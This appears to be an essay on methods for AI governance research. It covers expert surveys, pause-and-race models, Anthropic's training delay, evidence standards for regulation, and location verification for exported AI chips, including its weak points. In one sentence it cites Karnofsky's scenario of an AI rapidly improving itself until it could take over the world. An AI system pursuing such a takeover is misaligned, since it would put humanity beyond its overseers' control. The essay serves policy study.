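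This near-unanimous agreement is little help in deciding whether to act. The survey didn't ask respondents to weigh trade-offs, so they could support all 50 statements without choosing between them. Schuett and colleagues suspected that fewer people would have agreed if the statements had been less abstract and had specified how to carry out each practice. An expert who wants "third-party model audits", for example, may oppose a particular audit law. The survey is best read as a record of which ideas specialists already considered respectable in 2023.

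A Delphi study is a more structured method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers in between. The traditional version is used to reach consensus, while a "Policy Delphi" is used to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 people in all.

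The experts rated how desirable and how probable several possible developments were. While 86% considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, only 28% thought it likely or very likely. About 48% wanted severe safety restrictions on larger and more capable models, but 9% expected them within a few years. Nobody rated AI developing too fast for governments to keep up as desirable, but 81% expected it.

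Researchers should rate desirability and probability separately because a combined score doesn't show what kind of work is needed. On a five-point scale, an excellent treaty that nobody expects (5 for desirability, 1 for probability) and a disaster that everybody expects (1 and 5) both average 3, but researchers would need to work on getting the treaty adopted and on preparing for the disaster.

Rating a policy by its chance of passing can also be circular, because that chance depends partly on whether legislators think the policy is good. If experts mark a policy down because it is unlikely to pass, and legislators read the low mark as a judgement of its effects, the policy becomes even less likely to pass. Something like this may have happened in the Delphi. The experts called citizen participation desirable but ranked it last among their priorities, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that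 doubts about feasibility may have affected the ranking. The probability of passing still matters when researchers choose a project, but they should record it separately from their rating of the policy's effects.

The percentages are fragile because the panel had only about 22 respondents, so 9% is two people. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which the authors think may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The panel also focused more on existing European policy than on extreme risks, so its ratings can't be applied to a worldwide halt.

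### Modelling

Researchers can use a model to make their assumptions explicit and work out what follows from them. The model needs numbers, which often come from judgement, and its results depend on the assumptions. The most useful result is often a threshold at which the recommendation changes.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a catastrophe ruins both countries. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the loss from a catastrophe, C, be larger than 1.

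A much simpler version with invented odds shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the rival pauses and losing is worth nothing. If the country pauses too, it has an even chance of winning eventually, worth 0.5. If it races, it has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 90% chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C. Racing is better only if C is below about 1.8. If the loser of a safe race still gets half the value of winning, the threshold drops to about 0.4.

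In the full model, too, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Under some conditions, both countries would rather pause together but each fears that the other will cheat, so the outcome depends on trust. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

This weakens the claim that a pause can never serve a country's own interests. It doesn't show that a pause serves the interests of the United States or China today, because nobody has measured C as their leaders see it. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and open letters as signs that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI, but public fear is only indirect evidence of what a government would risk. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

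### A worked case: delaying frontier training

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company had delayed training. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect the files containing the model from theft. This is a far smaller action than a national pause or a worldwide halt.

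The main argument for slowing or stopping is that safety research needs time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that developers pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

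Many employees of frontier AI developers want the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, which is different from asking for a pause.

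Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slower AI development but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by the United States alone and much weaker against one that China verifiably joins. The argument about benefits applies to both, since delaying a medical discovery harms the people it would have cured, whichever countries agree to the delay. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and Lifland's group campaigns for slower development, so neither is neutral.

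How much a delay would improve safety depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Under Gan's assumptions, safety research has to cut the danger of the most advanced model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

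Gan also separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which comes with each advance. A pause stops the advances but leaves existing models running. If developers do no safety work in the meantime, the world spends longer exposed to the current models and faces the same danger from the next ones. Most of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the percentages are illustrations. Whether a pause helps would still depend on safety research even if the inputs were quite different.

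Researchers have also estimated how long particular measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back their arrival by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its other research.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how such a period would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of compute that developers may spend on making AI more capable.

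| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
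| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates in the table are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on the project's blog, so an error in the model could affect the whole table. For the waiting-period figures, Lifland assumes that the rule applies the whole time AI is speeding up AI research, which is a stronger condition than a company's experiment would impose.

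If the model is roughly right, it is a mistake to support the six-week delay mainly because it gives the world more time. The model also suggests that restricting how developers use AI models and compute in research gives the world more time than postponing a single run. Both findings can help a legislator decide what to put in a bill.

But the estimate is little help in judging whether Anthropic was right to delay. The delay's stated purpose was better security and alignment, and a company might fix a serious weakness in six weeks even if the rest of the field hardly slowed. A small delay might also make it easier for other companies to accept a larger one, or let them catch up with Anthropic. A forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure how either effect would change safety, or show whether a long pause would be desirable. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race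 where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland's estimate concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about facts. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and, in Lifland's reading of his essay, that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Evidence about the progress of alignment research or the size of the lead could reduce their disagreement.

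A simple way to find disagreements about values is to imagine that everyone accepts the same forecasts. Suppose three legislators agree that a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% and delay a treatment that would have saved a million lives. One might support the pause because it protects everybody, including future generations. Another might give more weight to patients who are already ill, and the third might care most about which country leads afterwards. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement, although they would help each legislator understand what the choice involves.

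A single number in a model can hide value judgements. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the 15% risk of catastrophe is a factual estimate, but C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning, is largely a value judgement. Gan handles this better by reporting catastrophe risk and customers' loss of services separately and leaving readers to weigh them.

People don't always have to resolve their disagreements before they act. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a policy for different reasons. They think this is most appropriate when the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. They had in mind the divide between people worried about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much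 more powerful systems later. Both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect elections now and the other to keep societies capable of handling bigger problems.

In the debate about pausing, Lifland rejects much of the reasoning in Amodei's essay but supports its proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. A study of how well those evaluators work would therefore be useful to both sides, however that debate is resolved.

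Stix and Maas describe three limits of such agreements. First, an agreement can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. This might happen with waiting periods. Amodei and Lifland both like the idea, but Lifland wants a longer wait than 60 to 90 days, and a period that seems reasonable to one may soon seem inadequate to the other. Second, settling early can cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. Third, people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", and discover later that they never agreed on a policy. The high agreement in the 2023 survey may have the same problem. Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to a concrete policy, for instance a certification scheme with named safety tests.

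### How much evidence to require before regulating

Some of the dispute about AI rules is over how much evidence governments should need before they regulate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that demand too much will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

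In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on basing policy on evidence than Casper and colleagues do. But they also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harms after release. The two groups therefore agree on much of what a government should do first. Their difference matters more for restrictive rules, where Casper and colleagues are warier of treating missing evidence as a reason to wait.

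Ojanen and colleagues are right that waiting is also a decision with consequences. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in 1982: a technology's risks are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to regulate. The historical examples are weaker evidence, because a list of cases where regulators waited too long can't show how often they acted too soon. Tobacco companies were wrong about the danger, but other industries have faced alarms that turned out to be false.

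The evidence needed to justify a rule should depend on how much harm the rule could do and how easily it can be reversed. Requiring companies to report incidents is fairly cheap and easy to reverse, and the reports will show whether stronger rules are necessary, so modest evidence is enough. A compulsory pause could delay medical and economic progress by years, which is a reason to require more evidence. But when an accident might be irreversible, researchers can't wait for accident statistics. They have to rely on evidence they can observe beforehand, such as test results, near misses and progress in alignment.

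Some of that evidence will not exist unless governments require it. Larsen and Dean's proposal begins with regular, independently verified disclosures of how AI companies divide their compute between customers, capabilities research and other work. Together with measurements of what safety research achieves, these disclosures would help narrow the range for the productivity figure on which Gan's conclusions depend. Legislators who are undecided about a pause, or who oppose one, could therefore support compulsory disclosure now.

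## How to research the way an action would be carried out

A legislator who supports a rule still needs to know whether it will work as written. Six things can go wrong: the government may lack the legal authority, the technology may not exist, the agency in charge may be too small, the cost may be too high, violations may go unpunished, and the people the rule regulates may evade it. Each problem needs a different research method. The table's example is the rule that would require exported AI chips to report their location.

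| Part | Question for the chip location rule | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can the Commerce Department require checks already, or does it need a new law? | Legal analysis |
| Technical means | Can anyone tell where a chip is if its owner lies? | A prototype, followed by attempts to fool it |
| Institutional capacity | Could officials follow up every alarm? | Interviews with officials, budget records |
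| Cost | What would servers, software and inspections cost each year? | Costing |
| Enforcement | How often would honest owners fail a check? | A pilot in a few places |
| Response of those regulated | What would smugglers do instead? | Court records, interviews with companies |

### Legal authority

Lawyers often start by asking what a government could do without a new law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) did this in a memorandum on US federal powers over frontier models, written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force. The memorandum considers an ambitious scheme in which the government would track and license AI hardware and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release. It reviews existing powers in eleven sections, starting with the most relevant, and concludes that they could not support the whole scheme, but some could support parts of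 it.

For example, the Commerce Department already uses export rules to license sales of advanced chips abroad. But those rules generally don't apply to software published for anyone to use, so they do little to stop a company from releasing a model openly.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad powers over industry. Biden's order used it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. LawAI thought the public arguments against this use were legally dubious, but noted that officials had mostly used the same power for one-off surveys of an industry. One weakness of relying on old powers is that a new president can drop the policy without asking Congress, as President Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025. Another section of the act protects companies from antitrust suits if they follow a voluntary agreement that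 the president has approved. According to LawAI, developers could use such an agreement to pause their training runs or limit how much those runs grow.

LawAI uses phrases such as "reasonably likely" to describe the chance that the government will use each power. It doesn't estimate how likely a court would be to block that use, because that would depend on the details. A president's lawyers would therefore have to pick one or two of the powers, draft an order and look for ways to challenge it.

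The legal question is easier for chip location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could make verification a condition of exporting. The Chip Security Act would require BIS to do so.

### Technical means

Governments often write rules that depend on technology nobody has built. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of technical research, and found examples in all three. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but there was no way to detect unreported training. Biden's executive order promoted the detection of AI-generated content, which was difficult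 unless the content carried a watermark. Chinese rules required companies to stop their algorithms from spreading "negative information", but no technique could guarantee that a model would always follow a set of values.

Companies can still obey some of these rules. For instance, a developer can notify the Commission, even though the tool for detecting developers who don't is missing.

Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall led more than 30 experts in mapping the unsolved technical problems in AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) sorts these problems by what people want to govern (data, compute, models or deployment) and by what they may need to do (assess a system, gain access to it, verify claims about it, keep it secure, turn broad goals into workable standards or monitor trends in AI). A summary by the think tank interface, which has the same title, describes hardware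 mechanisms for governance as promising but largely unproven.

One gap has partly closed since 2024, when the experts wrote that there was no way to know where an exported chip was or who owned it. By 2026, engineers had built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia had developed its own version. Tracking ownership is still a problem, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set up a central registry.

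Another question on the map was how to protect location checks on chips from fake GPS signals. The leading method avoids this problem by not using GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls.

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

The method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message.
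2. The chip replies using a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.
4. Since no signal can travel faster than light, this time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so the maximum distance is the speed multiplied by half the delay. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 200 × 3 = 600 km away by fibre, and at most 900 km away by any means. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

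A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Beijing or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The rule should therefore make owners responsible for producing a fast reply, and officials should treat repeated failures as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes estimating the most likely location from past delays. This can be more precise, but it assumes that the network is behaving normally. In an example, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre in each direction, so a reply within 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 100 km. But the physical limit for fibre is 600 km, so an owner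 with a fast private line could keep the chip well outside the 100 km circle and still pass.

Avellar and Grunewald list fast private connections among the method's weak points. An attacker might also take over a landmark server. Delaying replies is easier, but if the rule requires fast replies, a delay only draws attention to the chip. The method also can't find chips in transit or in a warehouse, because it only works on chips that are running and connected to a network.

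The secret key is another weak point, since someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract it and have a different device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their small-scale tests were promising, with up to 100% accuracy, but we don't yet know how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

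### Cost, capacity and enforcement

Published estimates of the cost differ widely. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, or roughly $13 million to $63 million in total over five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less than $1 million over several years for setting up and maintaining a system with several dozen servers. Both cite *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald also works. A researcher should check what each total includes before using either. The difference hardly matters for this decision, though, because even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million exported chips, is $12.50 per chip, and these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

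Following up the alarms is harder. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and they think even the $450 million the administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year would not fully solve this. They therefore favour checks that exporters or accredited auditors can do, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

Court records can show how people try to deceive inspectors. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced equipment that had already gone to China with replica servers that didn't work but had copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could miss the replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking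 that the machines run.

They also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips, for example to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of a large shipment has gone missing, a request for 50 chips has a 92% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since staff already replace faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, they replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

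Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. This would be a good pilot because it would show how often honest owners miss the deadline. It could also help settle the argument over location signals. Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, a demand the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls a catch-22. A trial on several thousand chips would be a reasonable compromise.

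Even perfect location checks would leave a large loophole, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a country where they are allowed. Researchers should look for such workarounds before the rule takes effect. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities.

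### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The House committee voted unanimously for the Chip Security Act in March. In July, Beijing responded angrily to the plan to put the act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, seeing them as a danger to world trade in components (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In early December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

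On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days. According to a former White House official quoted in the article, it would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the rental loophole.

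Companies have begun to use location verification voluntarily. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes the software as an optional update, so a smuggler would presumably not install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. These examples show that location checks can work when the owner cooperates, but catching an uncooperative owner is harder.

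The timetable is less certain. Avellar and Grunewald think delay-based checks could be ready in about a year, which is also the most time the March version of the bill allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates them as highly feasible, but estimates they will take two to four years. If the longer estimate is right, the Commerce Department will have to rely on audits at first.

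### Proposals that nobody has drafted

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thinks AI governance has too many researchers and too few people promoting their ideas. He estimates that there are at least three researchers for every advocate, and would move money and jobs from research to advocacy. He argues that the imbalance leaves many good policies "orphaned", because nobody has turned them into a usable text or shown them to someone who could adopt them.

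He lists eleven examples. In 2020, researchers proposed that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous profits, but nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. Others proposed that the government assure developers that they can discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

Green-Lowe wants researchers to write such documents themselves, or at least specify who should do what. He says that a useful bill can be only three pages long, and that busy politicians will usually choose something easy to act on over a list of considerations.

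Drafting can reveal problems that a literature review would miss. When Green-Lowe's group wrote a model bill, people kept asking which government department would run the proposed new office. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told the group that the institute didn't want to enforce AI safety rules, so the group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Green-Lowe also discusses a proposal to ban autonomous weapons weighing less than 400 grams, a number that seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding bullets. Anyone drafting the ban would have to find a better reason for the limit.

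He estimated the imbalance himself, and he ran an organisation that would benefit from more money for advocacy. The list also omits some work. When discussing tracking and other features for AI chips, he wrote that he knew of no papers with concrete estimates of time and cost, although Brass and Aarne had published a costing of location checks in 2024.

A more serious objection is that detailed drafting is wasted if the policy is wrong, and harmful if someone adopts it. Green-Lowe's argument strengthens this objection, because if a finished text makes a good policy easier to pass, it does the same for a bad one. Reuel and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules on registering AI systems or approving them before sale could burden researchers and protect large companies from competition without making products safe.

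This objection is strong for rules that are restrictive or hard to reverse, such as a licensing system, but weak for the antitrust letter, which a lawyer could draft in a few days and an official could decline to sign. For most proposals, a sensible compromise is to write a rough draft early to find the problems, and polish it once there is a good case for the policy.

### When a better design changes the verdict

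Research on implementation can rescue an action as well as rule it out, because it can find a cheaper or less harmful design.

Suppose 1,000 foreign data centres hold controlled chips, inspecting one costs $50,000, and catching smugglers is worth $30 million a year to the United States. (These numbers are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if compute stopped limiting AI progress.) Inspecting every site once a year would cost $50 million, so the rule would have a net cost of $20 million a year.

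Avellar and Grunewald recommend using location signals first and saving inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious results. If 5% of sites raise an alarm, inspecting them costs $2.5 million. The servers cost another $12.5 million at the authors' highest estimate, which brings the total to $15 million, so the rule now has a net benefit of $15 million. This assumes that both designs catch the same number of smugglers. If the signals missed half of them, the benefit before costs would fall from $30 million to $15 million and the rule would break even.

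The design also affects how much a rule harms lawful buyers. The government can learn little about what an owner is doing with a chip from a signal that shows roughly where it is. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to have a licence, which would be checked before a chip could connect. This check is much closer to the remote off-switch that opponents of the current bill fear, so someone could reasonably support the current bill and oppose Foster's.

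A rule can also look better when it replaces a stricter one. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes tying chip exports to security features such as location checks that don't reveal sensitive data. An official who would reject location checks as an extra burden on trade might accept them as a replacement for a ban.

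## How to research uncertainties that affect many actions

Whether chip controls will still matter in five years depends on whether compute keeps limiting AI progress. Lawyers and engineers can make a chip location rule work as written, but they can't settle that question, which is one of five uncertainties that come up in almost every debate about AI policy.

| Uncertainty | One answer | The opposite answer |
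|---|---|---|
| When will transformative AI arrive? | Within a few years: favours steps that companies and existing laws already allow, and counts against slow projects such as building a new auditing profession | In decades: favours training experts and building agencies, and counts against fixing detailed rules now |
| How fast will progress then run? | Over months: favours limits that governments agree in advance, and counts against waiting for accidents to guide policy | Over a decade or more: favours rules that governments adjust as they learn, and counts against emergency powers |
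| How hard is it to align AI with human intent? | Very hard: favours an international halt, and counts against a national project to win the race | Fairly easy: favours helping careful developers stay ahead, and counts against a long pause |
| Will compute stay scarce? | Yes: favours export controls, location checks and a cap on training | No: favours rules on how people use AI and defences against misuse, and counts against all the chip measures |
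| How far apart are the US and China? | Far: favours an American pause that uses the lead to gain time | Close: favours a joint agreement, and counts against pausing alone |

People often confuse the speed of AI progress with its starting date. In a 2022 list of research questions, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described three possible speeds. AI that is not very capable might improve itself within weeks until it could take over the world. AI might take 5 to 10 years to turn a world like today's into one whose economy doubles every year. In the slowest case, clear signs might appear well over a decade before any point of no return. Governments could then spend years negotiating, whereas in the fastest case they would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

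Karnofsky thought the difficulty of alignment was central because it affects how to handle a trade-off. Most steps that help responsible people build transformative AI first also speed up the race, and most steps that encourage caution make it more likely that someone less responsible wins. Good evidence that alignment is very hard would justify a large effort to persuade people to coordinate, while good evidence that it isn't would justify helping particular companies or countries move faster.

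Compute matters because governments can count it. Two companies can't use the same chip at once, but anyone with access to a trained model or a training method can easily copy it. Researchers from nine institutions make this distinction in an agenda on pacing AI development, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. If compute stopped mattering, governments would mostly be trying to control things that are easy to copy.

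Clark also summarises a strategy paper in which RAND, an American research institute, treats two more uncertainties as equally basic: whether countries could cooperate to restrain AI, and whether one country could suppress another's programme. Both concern what governments would do, so anyone studying a treaty should add them to the five in the table. RAND also asks whether any country could turn a lead into lasting dominance. If the technology spreads too quickly for that, a lead still gives a country time to pause, but little else.

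The uncertainties also affect one another. For example, if AI doubles the speed of AI research, a six-month lead amounts to a year of progress at the old pace.

### How hard this research is

In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, named three bottlenecks. Few people shared the programme's concern for the very long-term future. The field lacked strategic clarity about which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. It was hard to design projects that would provide this clarity, especially for researchers who didn't share the programme's perspective. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to do better, but it wasn't clear that they had got much further.

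A commenter who had helped governments plan for the long term was surprised to see impressive forecasting but almost none of the basic steps that planners take in other fields, such as listing plausible goals, comparing scenarios and running tabletop exercises. Staff at several research institutes had told the commenter that nobody was doing this work. It didn't seem especially hard to the commenter, who had found it fairly easy to derive policies from the goal that key decision-makers should be well equipped to decide in a crisis.

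Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the commenter's goal, sometimes because people doubted it would make much difference.

The two probably had different standards. A goal few people would object to is enough to start advising a government, but a funder about to spend a large sum wants to know that the goal is among the best available. Muehlhauser's evidence that the work is hard is also weaker than it looks, because outsiders can't criticise or build on private work.

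In his list of questions, Karnofsky tried to break the problem into projects. For most questions, he gave the decisions that an answer would affect, a way to start, and a guess at who was already working on it. One question is which experimental results would change people's minds about how hard alignment is. Another is how much better or worse it would be for one country to develop transformative AI before another. He guessed that several of the questions had fewer than 10 people working on them. He knew of no plausible proposal for what an AI company should do if it finds itself close to transformative AI.

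The commenter was right that there was little public work in 2021, but far more people have tried since then. Barnett and Scher have published their long agenda, and RAND's paper compares seven strategies, from a worldwide moratorium to leaving AI to the market. As Muehlhauser expected, more work has not quickly produced a consensus. RAND's main conclusion, in Clark's summary, is that nobody knows which strategy is best, so the United States should keep its options open.

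More importantly, researchers can now measure some things they could only argue about in 2021, including how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of Muehlhauser's career advice has also become less useful. He suggested building credibility over many years for a "crunch time" that he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, but anyone who thinks it has begun has little time left to prepare.

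### Methods

Clarke distinguishes exploratory strategy research, which looks for the questions that matter, from targeted research, which tries to answer a specific question. An example of a targeted question is how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling. Trend measurement and forecasting need a well-defined question, so they suit targeted research. Scenarios, historical comparison and nearcasting can suit either.

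The most direct method is to measure a trend and extend it. The British government's AI Security Institute tested language models released between 2022 and October 2025 on abilities that matter for security, such as hacking, for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Small errors in the estimated growth rate quickly become large as the trend is extended. An ability that doubles every six months increases 16-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months increases 64-fold.

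Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One way to rate a task's difficulty is to time skilled people doing it, which is cheap for a task that takes an hour but very expensive for one that takes a month.

Forecasters combine trends with other evidence and put a probability on an outcome. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down.

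The forecasters changed their forecasts mainly because of one new estimate from METR, so a legislator who hears both the estimate and the forecast should not count them as separate pieces of evidence. A forecast that can change this much in three months is a poor basis for a fixed timetable, but it is still useful if the forecasters explain what would change it again.

When there is no trend to measure, researchers can look at how long comparable things have taken. A crude version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of past failures. If each of the roughly 70 years people have worked on AI without reaching human level counts as one failure, the chance of success within the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a much more careful version in 2021. The method was reasonable when there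 was little other evidence, but it leaves out what today's AI systems can do, so direct measurements should now count for much more. Historical comparison is still useful for questions about governments, such as whether rivals keep arms agreements, because those questions have no equivalent of a benchmark.

Scenarios are detailed stories about how events might unfold. They are better for testing plans than for predicting, since any detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. Karnofsky imagined many situations that an AI company or government might face as it approached transformative AI, worked out its best moves in each, and looked for what they had in common. He found that protecting trained models from theft was very important and very hard in a wide range of situations.

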